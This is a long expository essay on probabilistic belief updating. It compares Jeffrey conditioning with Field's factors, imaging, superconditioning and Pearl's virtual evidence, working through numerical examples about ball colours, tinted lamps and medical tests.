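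*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* uses this to argue that the rule can't be completed. How much a second look should change a person's beliefs depends on whether they have already had a first. Their credence of 0.4 in blue doesn't settle that, because they could have arrived at it in many other ways. They may remember the first look, but if they can't put its special features into words, they may remember only that the ball looked more blue than green. That isn't enough to determine that an identical look should now leave their beliefs almost unchanged. Even if the looks differ because a cat has come into view between them, the second should still hardly change their beliefs.

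Suppose two visitors to the shed both give 0.4 to blue, one after a bluish glimpse and the other, who hasn't looked, because of something Ida said. The first has a credence of 0.83 that the ball looks bluish in this light, and the second has 0.58. The same bluish glimpse now raises the first visitor's credence in blue to 0.444 and the second's to 0.509. So a person's present credences can keep a record of an earlier look, as long as they cover the lighting as well as the ball. According to the article, a suitable partition does have to include such things as the lighting and the working of one's eyes, but this weakens the case for Jeffrey's rule, because such a partition is about as hard to produce as the observation sentences that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

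### Forty looks at different things

Field's proposal fails when the looks are all at the same thing. When they are at different things, fixing the final credence can be the bigger mistake. Trpin's *Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2019) describes a microbiologist, Freya, whose sample contains one of two strains of bacteria. Each part of the sample shows a certain characteristic with probability 0.75 if the strain is A, and every part shows it if the strain is B. Freya starts with a credence of 0.5 in each strain, then inspects 40 different parts. Each time, she ends up 70% sure that the part has the characteristic.

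In fact the strain is B and the characteristic is present every time. Yet if Freya follows Jeffrey's rule, her credence in A rises to 0.6 after one inspection, 0.8 after five and about 0.99 after 40. Starting with a strong opinion favoring B would only delay this. Trpin concludes that the rule can lead people badly astray even when their evidence isn't misleading, meaning that they are always more confident of the truth about each part than of its negation.

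Before the first inspection, Freya's credence that the characteristic was present was 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875. The inspection lowered it to 0.7, which divided the odds by 3. In terms of Carnap's worry, the inspection was evidence against the characteristic for someone who expected it this strongly, even though 0.7 sounds like mild support.

If each inspection really gives mild support, we should instead fix the factor by which it multiplies the odds that the characteristic is present. Suppose this factor is 7/3, which would raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.7. The first inspection then raises Freya's credence in the characteristic to 0.942 and her credence in B to 0.538. After 40 inspections, her credence in B is about 0.998. We can multiply the factors because she inspects a different part each time, and the parts are independent given the strain. Trpin accepts that if she kept inspecting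 the *same* part, she would have nothing to update on after the first look.

### Does the order matter?

Conditioning gives the same result whatever order the evidence comes in. Under Jeffrey's rule, the order can matter if we describe each experience by the credence it leads to. In the simplest case, one glimpse sets the visitor's credence that the ball is blue to 0.4 and another sets it to 0.6, so the final credence is whichever value comes last.

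A less obvious case involves two partitions. The numbers come from an example of Jeffrey's that Wagner corrects, though the ball is an addition. Suppose the visitor also wonders whether the ball is rough or smooth:

| | Rough | Smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Not blue | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A good look at the ball first raises the visitor's probability that it is blue from 0.3 to 0.5. Her probability that it is rough falls from 0.5 to 0.452, because she thinks blue balls are more often smooth than other balls. She then touches the ball through a thick glove, which raises rough back to 0.5 and lowers blue to 0.489.

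If the touch comes first and each experience sets the same credence as before, the touch leaves rough at 0.5, where it already was, so nothing changes. The look then raises blue to 0.5 and lowers rough to 0.452. Diaconis and Zabell proved in 1982 that the two orders give the same result only if neither experience alone would have changed the credences in the other partition, but here the look changes the credence in rough.

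| | Final credence in blue | Final credence in rough |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then touch | 0.489 | 0.5 |
| Touch, then look, with the same final credences | 0.5 | 0.452 |
| Touch, then look, with the same factors | 0.489 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from Field's formula. When the touch came second, it raised the odds of rough by a factor of 23/19, so it was weak evidence for rough. In the second row, the touch had a factor of 1, so it was no evidence. If the touch comes first with its original factor, it raises the credence in rough to 0.548, and the look then brings all four credences to the same values as when the look came first.

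Wagner therefore accepts that the same learning in a different order should lead to the same result, but calls it "profoundly mistaken" to represent the same learning by the same final credences. His method depends on using odds. Jeffrey once tried to simplify it by multiplying the probabilities themselves. In the example, the touch multiplies the probability of rough by 21/19 and that of smooth by 21/23. The original credences of 0.5 each then become 0.553 and 0.457, which add up to more than 1. Odds don't have this problem, because they can be any positive number. Jeffrey later repaired his version by rescaling, but never published the correction.

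#### Whether the experiences were really the same

Philosophers have also defended Jeffrey's rule by questioning the examples used against it. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative*, argues that when a change of order seems to matter, the experiences are usually not the same ones in a different order. In an example from Daniel Osherson, looking at a patch of sky raises someone's credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.7. If a weather forecast had first lowered their credence to 0.3 and the look had still brought it to 0.7, Osherson says, they must have seen a more threatening sky. The first look multiplied the odds of rain by 7/3. The same factor would raise a credence of 0.3 only to 0.5, and reaching 0.7 would take a factor of 49/9, more than twice as large.

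Lange treats a puzzle from Brian Skyrms in a similar way. If someone glimpses a crow at night and ends with a low credence that it is black, they seem to have evidence against the hypothesis that all crows are black. Skyrms joked that one could refute many theories "just by running around at night". Lange answers that a crow in the dark looks roughly the way any dark-colored object would, so the glimpse should slightly raise the odds that it is black.

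A harder case is Roger Rosenkrantz's child, who has spilled some paint and watches a parent's face. A scowl that turns into laughter is good news, but the reverse is not. Lange says these are two different pieces of evidence, a softening face and a hardening one. Petersen finds this too simple, because a film of one could be the film of the other run backwards. But if the child cares about the parent's mood *now*, the order of the frames is part of the evidence. The two sequences are then different evidence, just as "the book was on the table and then on the floor" differs from the reverse.

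In other cases, the order of the evidence shouldn't matter. Döring imagines an investigator who estimates where a bomb went off in an airplane by noting which rows of seats are still intact. It would be absurd for the estimate to depend on which row the investigator noticed first.

#### Must the factors stay fixed?

Wagner proved in 2002 that keeping the factors fixed is enough to make the order irrelevant, and that under fairly weak conditions it is also necessary. In 2009 Jonathan Weisberg used this result to argue against any attempt to say what an experience should do to a person's credences. If order shouldn't matter, the factors have to be fixed, as Field proposed, and Garber's objection then applies.

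*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* replies that Wagner's conditions don't hold in Garber's example. They require that, for any two members of one partition, some member of the other is compatible with both. When both looks are about whether the ball is blue, the two partitions are the same, and no member of the second is compatible with both "blue" and "not blue".

The shed example confirms that the factors can then vary without making the order matter. Suppose one glimpse is bluish and another isn't. If the bluish one comes first, the visitor's credence rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and then returns to 0.3. If it comes second, her credence falls to 0.19 and then returns to 0.3. The bluish glimpse has a factor of 14/9 in the first order and 11/6 in the second, but her final credence is the same. So one can reject Field's fixed numbers for repeated looks at one thing and still hold that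 the order of the looks doesn't matter.

### Imaging on uncertain evidence

Imaging as Lewis defined it makes a proposition certain, so it can't handle a glimpse either. The most direct way to extend it copies Jeffrey's rule. Image the old credences on A, image them separately on not-A, and average the results with weights q and 1 − q:

P_new(C) = q × P_A(C) + (1 − q) × P_not-A(C)

This is known as Jeffrey imaging. Like ordinary imaging, it works in some cases where the corresponding form of conditioning is undefined. Marchetti and Antonucci (2018), in *Imaginary Kinematics*, give the example of Celeste, who is swimming in a lake and sees some black birds that look like swans. She has always been certain that no swan is black, but a sailor tells her that there are black swans in the area. If she now wants to give their existence a credence of 0.1, Jeffrey's rule is undefined, but Jeffrey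 imaging requires only a nearest world in which some swans are black.

However, Jeffrey imaging isn't idempotent. Suppose the ball may be navy (a1), turquoise (a2) or green (b), and let A be the proposition that it is blue (navy or turquoise). Green is the only not-A world, so it is the nearest one to both navy and turquoise. The nearest A-world to green is turquoise. The visitor starts out certain that the ball is navy, and after each of several looks her credence that it is blue is 0.5.

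| | Navy | Turquoise | Green | Credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one look | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After two looks | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After three looks | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At the second look, imaging on A leaves navy with 0.5 and moves green's 0.5 to turquoise. Imaging on not-A puts everything on green. The average gives navy 0.25. Her credence in A stays at 0.5, but probability has moved from navy to turquoise by way of green, and more will move with every look. Repetition therefore has an unwanted effect. She grows no more or less confident that the ball is blue, but she gradually becomes convinced that, if it is blue, it is turquoise. Under Jeffrey's rule, a second look that left A at 0.5 would have changed nothing.

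Jeffrey imaging also violates a condition that Eva and Hartmann propose in *The Logic of Partial Supposition*, that raising one's credence in a proposition should never lower one's credence in something it entails. Jeffrey's rule meets this condition when it is applied to a proposition and its negation. In the table of rough and smooth balls, suppose the visitor raises her credence that the ball is blue and rough from 0.1 to 0.12, and the nearest alternative to a blue, rough ball is a blue, smooth one. Imaging on "blue and rough" makes rough certain, while imaging on its negation lowers rough to 0.4. Her new credence in rough is 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.4 = 0.472, down from 0.5, although she has become more confident in a proposition that entails it.

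Eva and Hartmann show that dividing the probability among several nearest worlds doesn't help, whatever fixed fractions one chooses. Dividing it in proportion to the worlds' existing credences doesn't help either. Eva and Hartmann are mainly interested in supposition, especially in decisions that one may fail to carry out. Someone may decide to play football on Sunday, but rain might prevent it, so a causal decision theorist may want to suppose only that playing has become more likely. It would be strange if that supposition made "I will play football or basketball" less likely.

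Both problems arise because Jeffrey imaging moves probability out of A even when A's probability is meant to rise. A rule that moves only as much probability as needed avoids them. To raise the credence in A from p to q, one can mix the *old* credences with their image on A, giving the image a weight of (q − p)/(1 − p). To lower it, one can use the image on not-A instead, with a weight of (p − q)/p. If the credence in A is already q, the weight is zero and no credence changes, so navy stays at 0.5 after the second look. In the other example, rough rises from 0.5 to 0.511.

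With conditioning in place of imaging, this recipe gives the same results as Jeffrey's rule. So there are two ways to extend imaging that both resemble Jeffrey's rule, and the more obvious one is worse. But the better one no longer preserves mixtures, a property for which some people value imaging. How much probability leaves each world now depends on the person's earlier credence in A, so pooling before a look and pooling after it can again give different answers.

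## Learning later that the lamp was tinted

Later news can also cancel evidence that someone already has. Suppose the shed has a lamp, and the ball looks blue in its light. The visitor's credence that the ball is blue rises from 0.3 to 0.68. Ida then tells her that the lamp has a blue tint, which makes balls of any color look blue. The ball's appearance no longer gives her a reason to think it is blue, so her credence should go back to 0.3.

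Philosophers call such news undercutting evidence. Konek, in *The Art of Learning*, contrasts it with rebutting evidence, which counts directly against a conclusion, such as Ida saying that the ball was red. In Konek's example, someone feels their left arm tingle and fears a heart attack, until a stranger points out that they have been leaning on that elbow for an hour. Leaning on the elbow had no bearing on whether they would have a heart attack before the tingling, but afterwards it is a good reason to stop worrying. Similarly, the lamp's tint is not evidence about the ball until the visitor has seen how the ball looks.

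### Why Jeffrey's rule can't undo the look

Let E be the proposition that the ball is blue and L the proposition that the lamp is tinted blue. Before the visitor looks, her credence in L is 0.1, and E and L are independent for her, so that credence stays at 0.1 whether she supposes that the ball is blue or that it isn't.

If the look moves her credence in E to q and she applies Jeffrey's rule to E and not-E, rigidity keeps both of those conditional credences at 0.1. Bayes' theorem then gives

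P_new(E | L) = 0.1 × q / [0.1 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q)] = q

So when she learns L, her credence in E stays at q, which here is 0.68. The 0.1 cancels, so the result doesn't depend on how likely she had thought the tint was.

The cause is rigidity, because a rule that leaves every credence conditional on E and on not-E unchanged can't make L relevant to E if L wasn't relevant before. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, notes that this restriction covers only the propositions the rule is applied to. Other propositions that start out independent can become dependent.

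In Gallow's version of the case, a coin toss decides a cube's color and a die roll decides the lighting, so there is no reason to doubt that the two are independent to begin with. A woman called Sabeen, who knows about the toss and the roll, sees that the cube looks red and later notices a trick light that can make a cube look any color.

Imaging doesn't help. Suppose the visitor uses the better of the two extensions of imaging to uncertain evidence, and the nearest world with a blue ball always has the same lamp as the original world. Then her credences about the ball and the lamp are the same as under Jeffrey's rule, and learning about the tint again leaves her credence at 0.68.

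### Weisberg's dilemma

How much a look should count depends on what a person already believes about the conditions. This idea is part of confirmational holism, and Christensen (1992) argued that Jeffrey's rule can't account for this dependence because the rule takes the shifted credence as given. Konek explains that Jeffrey was content to leave the size of the shift to training and skill. Christensen thought this left an important part of justification outside the theory.

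Suppose the ball has a 0.9 chance of looking blue if it is blue or the lamp is tinted, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. If the visitor knows that the lamp is tinted, seeing the ball look blue should multiply her odds of E by 0.9/0.9 = 1. If she knows that the lamp is plain, the factor should be 0.9/0.1 = 9. When her credence that the lamp is tinted is 0.1, she expects a ball of another color to look blue with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The factor is then 0.9/0.18 = 5, which raises her credence in E from 0.3 to 0.68.

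She could let the factor vary with her beliefs about the lamp, or follow Field and keep it at 5. If she then applies Jeffrey's rule to E and not-E, her final credence in E is as follows.

| Order of events | Factor depends on her beliefs about the lamp | Factor is always 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then news of the tint | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| News of the tint, then look | 0.3 | 0.68 |

Weisberg presented this dilemma in his 2009 article *Commutativity or Holism?* If the factor varies, the order of the evidence matters when it shouldn't, but if it is fixed, a look under a lamp the visitor knows to be tinted counts as much as any other. The first row is also wrong in both columns. Letting background beliefs determine the size of the shift gives the right answer when she hears about the lamp before looking, but it still doesn't let her correct herself if she hears about it afterwards.

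Weisberg later argued that the same problem affects both the theory of belief functions and ranking theory, which grades beliefs by how firmly a person holds them. In *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, Huber (2014) denies that it is a problem for either theory or for Jeffrey's rule.

### Conditioning on how the ball looks

The most direct reply is that the visitor learned that the ball *looks* blue. If she conditions on that, using the same chances as before, her credences change like this:

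| Ball | Lamp | Before the look | Chance of looking blue | After the look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | tinted | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.068 |
| Blue | plain | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.614 |
| Not blue | tinted | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.159 |
| Not blue | plain | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.159 |

Her credence in E is now 0.68, as before. But if she learns that the lamp is tinted, only the first and third rows remain, and her credence in E returns to 0.068/(0.068 + 0.159) = 0.3. If she learns instead that the lamp is plain, her credence rises to 0.79. In both cases she remains certain that the ball looked blue, and only how that fact bears on the ball's color changes.

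The order no longer matters either. If she hears about the tint first, the look has a factor of 1, so her probability stays at 0.3. Conditioning on appearances therefore avoids both sides of Weisberg's dilemma.

It works because seeing the ball look blue makes its color and the lamp's tint dependent. If the ball isn't blue, a tint would help explain why it looks blue, so her credence in the tint conditional on not-E rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Rigidity therefore fails for E and not-E, so Jeffrey's rule shouldn't have been applied to them. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, makes this diagnosis of Weisberg's argument and adds that Jeffrey's rule allows later correction when applied to a suitable partition, such as the four combinations of ball color and lamp tint here. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also defends the rule. Brian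 Miller argues that conditioning is only one part of a Bayesian account of perception, and that the other part need not preserve independence.

But the visitor needs some way to tell which partition is suitable. Yablo objects to the advice to condition only when rigidity holds, because one must already know the right credences to recognize those cases. He points out that even an invalid form of argument never leads people to a false conclusion if they avoid it whenever its conclusion is false. His objection applies less to conditioning on appearances, because the visitor can work out the four credences from opinions she held before she looked.

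Gallow raises a different objection, that the reply only moves the problem elsewhere. Suppose Sabeen conditions on "the cube appears red" and then learns that someone has slipped her a drug that makes her a bad judge of how colors appear to her. Her credence that the cube appears red is already 1, so the news can't lower it. The drug has to affect her judgment of appearances, because one that only changed how colors looked would be no harder to handle than a tinted lamp. The objection assumes that people can be wrong about how things appear to them, which Gallow allows one might deny.

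### Credences about appearances

As with the repeated glimpses, the reply works only if the visitor had credences about appearances before she looked. She needed a credence of 0.9 that a blue ball would look blue, and similar credences for other balls under each kind of lamp. Jeffrey's listener, who couldn't describe what made the voice sound like Gielgud's, had no such credences.

In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz (2018) asks how to design a robot that searches for mushrooms. Its visual sensor could send the same signal for a red cube under white light as for a white cube under red light. If the designer fixes the probability that each signal gives to each of these situations, a new signal will erase whatever the robot had already learned about the light. It is better to give the robot a probability for each signal in each situation and let it condition on the signal. The robot doesn't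 need to understand its own circuits, since its database can use bare tags such as "A" and "B" for the signals.

Schwarz suggests that an ideal agent may need an extra dimension of possibilities like these tags. This makes the requirement easier to accept, because an agent can have the probabilities without being able to describe its experiences. But if people have such tags, they can't consult them, so the tags are little help to someone who wonders whether a look has changed their mind by the right amount.

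Gallow's own proposal drops the propositions about appearances. On this view, if the lighting is normal, Sabeen's experience gives her the evidence that the cube is red; otherwise, it gives her no evidence about the cube's color. She starts with a credence of 0.9 in normal lighting and divides her credence about the cube equally between red and green. She shouldn't condition on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red". That would raise her credence in trick lighting from 0.1 to 0.18, although she had no more reason to expect the cube to look red under trick lighting than under normal lighting.

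If Sabeen instead keeps her credences about the lighting and updates on the evidence separately for each kind of lighting, her credence in red becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Learning that the lighting is a trick then returns it to 0.5. Conditioning on "the cube looks red" gives the same two numbers if normal lighting always shows the true color and trick lighting makes a cube of either color look red half the time. Gallow says that Sabeen needs no beliefs about which evidence goes with which lighting. In that case, something other than her credences has to determine how strongly the cube's looking red supports its being red.

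### Conditioning in a richer space

Adding a proposition about how the ball looks is one case of a general method, which Jeffrey called superconditioning. Diaconis and Zabell proved in 1982 that a shift in credences can be represented as conditioning on some proposition, perhaps in a richer space of possibilities, exactly when there is a number B such that for every world w

P_new(w) ≤ B × P_old(w)

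With finitely many worlds, this requires only that no world's probability rises from zero. To represent such a shift, one adds a proposition S whose probability in each world w is proportional to P_new(w)/P_old(w). For the visitor, S could have probability 1 if the ball is blue and 0.2 if it isn't. Conditioning on S then multiplies her odds of E by 5.

Gyenis (2014), in *Bayes rules all*, concludes that Jeffrey's rule on a finite partition is a special kind of conditioning in which people learn distinctions they couldn't express before. Gyenis extends the result to the rules of Field and Gallow. Konek proposes another rule, which isn't rigid, and shows that it too is equivalent to a restricted form of superconditioning.

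The existence of such a proposition is little evidence that the shift was reasonable. If the probability of S depends only on the ball, the visitor's probability stays at 0.68 when she learns about the tint. If it also depends on the lamp, as the probability of "the ball looks blue" does, her probability returns to 0.3. Diaconis and Zabell's condition allows both cases. It even allows the shift made by the tea-leaf reader, who need only have given a stock market crash some probability beforehand.

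Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, obtains a more demanding condition by considering all the credences a person might end up with. One can represent the possible shifts together as conditioning on the members of a partition if and only if the earlier credences are a weighted average of the possible later ones. The visitor meets this condition. The ball will look blue with probability 0.396, which would take her credence in E to 0.682, and otherwise her credence will fall to 0.050:

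0.396 × 0.682 + 0.604 × 0.050 = 0.3

The cat's owner who expects a strong drink to make her certain that the cat is in the kitchen doesn't meet Huttegger's condition. Her only possible later credence is 1, so a weighted average of her possible later credences can't equal her present credence of 0.5. The condition is a general form of Reflection, but it doesn't require her to have credences about her future credences.

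Huttegger regards the condition as at best necessary for rational learning, because the added propositions may be mathematical artifacts. Suppose a person will end up in one of two belief states, and in each they will be 90% sure that they are in the other. Both states are clearly flawed, yet the person's present credences can easily be a weighted average of the two.

### A sprain, or a sprain and a break

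Yablo would rather give up rigidity than look for a better proposition to condition on. When people learn that something is true, they often also get a hint about *how* it is true. Conditioning can't use the hint, because it is rigid. Active conditioning, the rule that gave 3/4 for the two coins, has this general form:

P_new(H) = the sum of P_new(the source presented f) × P_old(H | the source presented f) over all the facts f that it might have presented

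In an example that Yablo takes from Stephan Krämer, a patient with a sore ankle gives a sprain and a break a credence of 0.5 each and considers them independent. The doctor says that the ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken. This is true in exactly the same worlds as "the ankle is sprained", so conditioning on it leaves the credence in a break at 0.5. Yablo thinks that the credence should rise. If the patient has credence k that the doctor detected only a sprain, and 1 − k that the doctor detected both injuries, the new credence in a break is

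k × 1/2 + (1 − k) × 1 = 1 − k/2

which is 0.75 when k is 1/2. If the doctor had said "sprained, or sprained and bruised", the credence in a break would have stayed at 0.5. On this account, two sentences that are true in the same worlds can differ as evidence, so a set of worlds isn't enough to specify what someone has learned.

Yablo argues that if the doctor's extra words merely suggest that the ankle could be broken, they shouldn't change anything, because the patient already knew that. But the insurance assessor's solution still works. The patient can condition on the fact that the doctor *said* those words, and if doctors are three times as likely to mention a break when there is one, the patient's credence in a break rises to 0.75. Yablo recognizes this option but finds it "retrograde" to treat the words as the evidence instead of what they report.

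The value 0.75 also assumes that detecting only a sprain would leave the chance of a break at 0.5. If it would lower the chance to 0.2, the average would be 0.6. Yablo grants that detecting only a sprain might lower the chance, and accepts that no algorithm determines how seriously to take each possibility. The rule allows for undercutting evidence. If the patient later hears that the doctor picks the second diagnosis at random from a long list, k should rise to 1, which returns the credence in a break to 0.5. But the patient has to supply the new value of k, much as the visitor had to supply q for Jeffrey's rule.

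## Three medical tests, two of them positive

The patient with the sore ankle had no agreed figures for how strongly the doctor's words supported a break. Medical tests usually come with such figures, but people can still disagree about how to combine several results. Jacobs (2024) poses this problem in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*. A disease affects 5% of a population. A test for it is positive for 90% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and negative for 60% of those who don't (its specificity). Three tests give two positive results and one negative. How probable is the disease now?

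Jacobs calculates two answers, 4.3%, which is lower than the initial probability, and 7.3%, which is higher. The problem doesn't say whether one person took all three tests, and each answer fits a different assumption about this.

### One patient, three tests

Suppose first that one patient takes the test three times, and that the results are conditionally independent given the patient's health, as Omar's and Nora's reports were given the color of the light. A positive result has a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and a negative one has a factor of 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. The prior odds of disease are 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so the final odds are

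1/19 × 2.25 × 2.25 × 1/6 ≈ 0.044

| Results so far | Credence in disease |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| One positive | 0.106 |
| Two positives | 0.210 |
| Two positives and one negative | 0.043 |

The negative result outweighs the two positives because healthy people often test positive, while ill people rarely test negative. The two positives together multiply the odds of illness by about 5.1, and the negative divides them by 6. Jacobs calls this successive conditioning the "Pearl" update, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

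Jacobs argues informally for the higher answer. Before the tests, one would expect 42.5% of results to be positive, but two thirds were, so the probability of disease should go up. For a single patient, this argument fails because it ignores how much more a negative result reveals than a positive one. With a more specific test, the same three results would raise the probability. Jacobs and Stein (2023) use the same problem with a specificity of 95% in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*. A positive result then multiplies the odds of disease by 18, and the three results raise the probability to 64%.

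### Three people, one test each

Now suppose three people, drawn at random from the population, take one test each. One person's negative result is no evidence about the other two. Each person who tested positive has the disease with probability 9/85, or 10.6%, and the person who tested negative has it with probability 1/115, or 0.9%.

Nobody in this group has a probability of 7.3%. But if we pick one of the three at random without looking at their result, the probability that this person is ill is

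2/3 × 9/85 + 1/3 × 1/115 ≈ 0.073

This is Jeffrey's rule with a credence of 2/3 that the person tested positive. Jacobs calls it the "Jeffrey" update. Jacobs and Stein prove that, for any number of people, this average is the expected share of ill people among those tested.

They describe one update as being about an individual and the other as being about a population. But 7.3% is the expected share with the disease among these three people, not in the population they came from. If we know the disease affects 5% of the population, the next person to walk in still has a 5% chance of having it.

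If we don't know how common the disease is, we can use the averaging rule to estimate it. We treat 7.3% as the new prevalence and apply the rule to the same three results again, which gives 10.5%. With further rounds, the estimate approaches 53.3%, the prevalence at which two thirds of all tests would be positive. *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2025) gives a short proof that no round takes the predicted results further from the observed frequencies. The procedure is a case of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method.

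So the averaging rule is not idempotent when we use it this way. The rounds are steps in one calculation, and only the last figure is the estimate (a very rough one, with three people). Repeating them doesn't make the three results stronger evidence. Someone who already knows the prevalence should stop after the first round.

### Why a second positive result counts

Jacobs represents a test result by assigning each possibility a number between 0 and 1. A positive result assigns 0.9 to "ill" and 0.4 to "healthy", the probabilities of getting that result in each case. Updating multiplies the probability of each possibility by its number, then rescales so that the total is 1. This evidence is graded, so using it twice multiplies the probabilities by 0.81 and 0.16 instead of 0.9 and 0.4 before rescaling.

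A proposition is the special case in which every number is 0 or 1. Since 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1, using a proposition twice has the same effect as using it once, so learning again that the cat is indoors changes nothing. A positive test's numbers are not all 0 or 1, so a second positive test raises the probability of disease from 10.6% to 21%.

The contrast disappears if the worlds also specify the result of each test. The two positive results are then different propositions, like the two newspapers' reports of the Yankees' win, and conditioning on both gives the same credences as multiplying by the numbers.

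However, the numbers are 0.9 and 0.4 for both the first positive result and the second, so they don't distinguish a second test from a second reading of the same laboratory report. With graded evidence, someone has to keep count of the results, because a doctor who reads one positive report twice and multiplies twice will arrive at 21% when the right answer is 10.6%.

### Recording results in a multiset

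Jacobs records the results in a multiset, which is like a set except that it can contain the same thing more than once. Here it contains two positives and one negative. A set would contain only "positive" and "negative", without showing that there were two positives. A list would also record the order, which doesn't matter for this problem.

Successive conditioning uses the numbers of positive and negative results, while averaging uses only their proportions. With 2,000 positive results and 1,000 negative ones, the average would still be 7.3%, but successive conditioning would reduce a single patient's probability of illness almost to zero. With Jacobs and Stein's more specific test, the average would stay at 33%, and the single patient would almost certainly be ill.

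In practice, a doctor with such a record should doubt the assumptions behind it. In the original problem, an ill patient would test positive about 2,700 times out of 3,000 and a healthy one about 1,200 times, both far from 2,000. Perhaps some other condition keeps interfering with this patient's tests, in which case the results are not conditionally independent and multiplying the factors greatly exaggerates the evidence. If the results came from 3,000 different people, they would be a good reason to doubt that the prevalence was 5%.

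The multiset also doesn't record who took the tests. Two positives and one negative make the same multiset whether they come from one patient or three people, so the multiset doesn't determine which update to use.

When results arrive in batches, the order of the batches can still change the answer. Suppose a second batch contains one positive and two negatives. Jacobs finds that averaging over the first batch and then the second gives 5.9%, while the reverse order gives 6.1%. Averaging over all six results at once gives 5.7%, which is the expected share of ill people if six different people took the tests and the prevalence is 5%. The other two figures are wrong for that case because they are calculated using the expected share in one batch as the prevalence for the next.

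### Seventeen answers from specialists

Jacobs sent the problem to about a hundred academic colleagues in AI and medical statistics. He asked them how likely the three results were, how probable the disease was after those results, and how likely the same results would be if that new probability were the starting point. He told them not to ask for clarification, even about whether one person took all the tests, but to explain how they had read the problem. Seventeen replied before the deadline.

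The first question also has two answers. If three people took the tests, each result is positive with probability 0.425, so the probability of two positives and one negative is 3 × 0.425² × 0.575 = 0.3116, where the 3 counts the possible orders. If one patient took all three, the probability is 0.243 if the patient is ill and 0.288 if not. Weighting these by 5% and 95% gives 0.2858. Jacobs uses both answers, 0.3116 and 0.2858, as measures of how well a probability of disease fits the results.

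| Probability of disease | Fit, if three people took the tests | Fit, if one patient took them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (before the tests) | 0.3116 | 0.2858 |
| 4.3% (successive conditioning) | 0.3081 | 0.2861 |
| 7.3% (averaging) | 0.3220 | 0.2847 |

Averaging improves the fit for three people, and successive conditioning improves it for one patient. Jacobs proves that neither update can lower the fit by its own measure. Either update can lower the fit by the other's measure, and he chose the numbers so that both do.

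Most respondents from AI answered as if one patient had taken all the tests, and used successive conditioning. Most of those from medical statistics gave 0.3116 for the first question, and several explained that they were treating the tests as independent. Nobody used the averaging update. Three of the statisticians combined the fit for three people with successive conditioning, and the resulting drop didn't seem to worry them.

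Because the survey drew too few replies and he hadn't designed it as a systematic study, Jacobs concludes only that specialists don't all give the same answer. Some of the disagreement must come from the wording, which left people to make their own assumptions about who took the tests.

A drop in fit is a useful warning that someone may have switched between the two versions of the problem. A rise in fit is weaker evidence that an update is right, because the prior matters as well as the fit. A probability of zero would fit one patient's results better (0.288) than 4.3% does, and 53.3% would fit three people's results much better (0.444) than 7.3% does, but neither would be a reasonable conclusion from three tests when the prevalence is known.

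### A result seen in the dark

So far, the test results have been certain. Jacobs (2019), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, considers someone who reads a test result in the dark and is 80% certain that it is positive. In this example, the disease affects 1% of people, and the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. A positive result would raise the probability of disease to 15.4%, and a negative one would lower it to 0.1%.

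Jeffrey's rule uses the 80% as the new credence that the result is positive:

0.8 × 0.154 + 0.2 × 0.001 ≈ 0.123

Pearl's method of virtual evidence gives a different answer. It adds a new variable to the model, which stands for the uncertain observation and depends directly only on the test result. One then conditions on this variable in the ordinary way. Here, the 80% is the probability of getting this impression in the dark if the result is positive, and the probability of getting it if the result is negative is 20%. The impression therefore has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the person is ill and 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23 if not. The probability of disease becomes

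0.01 × 0.74 / (0.01 × 0.74 + 0.99 × 0.23) ≈ 0.031

The same "80% certain" leads to 12% or 3%, depending on how it is read. On Pearl's reading, the person still thinks the result is probably negative after the look. Their credence in a positive result was only 5.85% beforehand, and multiplying the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 raises it to about 20%.

Jacobs and Stein illustrate the difference with a club whose managers want 75% of the people inside to be rock fans and the rest pop fans. A device shows the doorman "rock" 75% of the time and "pop" otherwise, and he admits the next person in the queue only if they like the music it shows. If the device chooses again only after he admits someone, about 75% of those inside will be rock fans. This corresponds to Jeffrey's rule. If it chooses again after each person, admitted or not, the mix inside also depends on the queue. With 20% rock fans in the queue,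 only about 43% of those inside would be rock fans. The 75% then works like Pearl's 80%, as a weight to combine with the prior proportions, which here are those in the queue.

Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct beliefs after a surprise and Pearl's method to improve them with further evidence, but admits that this is vague. He also reports a distinction from Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche that is easier to apply. Jeffrey's rule requires the credence a person has after taking everything into account, while Pearl's method requires only the strength of the new evidence. Someone who says "I now think it's 80% likely that the result was positive" has given a credence to use in Jeffrey's rule. If they say "I read results correctly 80% of the time in this light", they have described the strength of the evidence, which is what Pearl's method uses.

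In another of Jacobs's examples, a homeowner is 70% sure they heard a burglar alarm that almost never rings without a burglary. The probability of a burglary is 69% on the first reading and 2% on the second.

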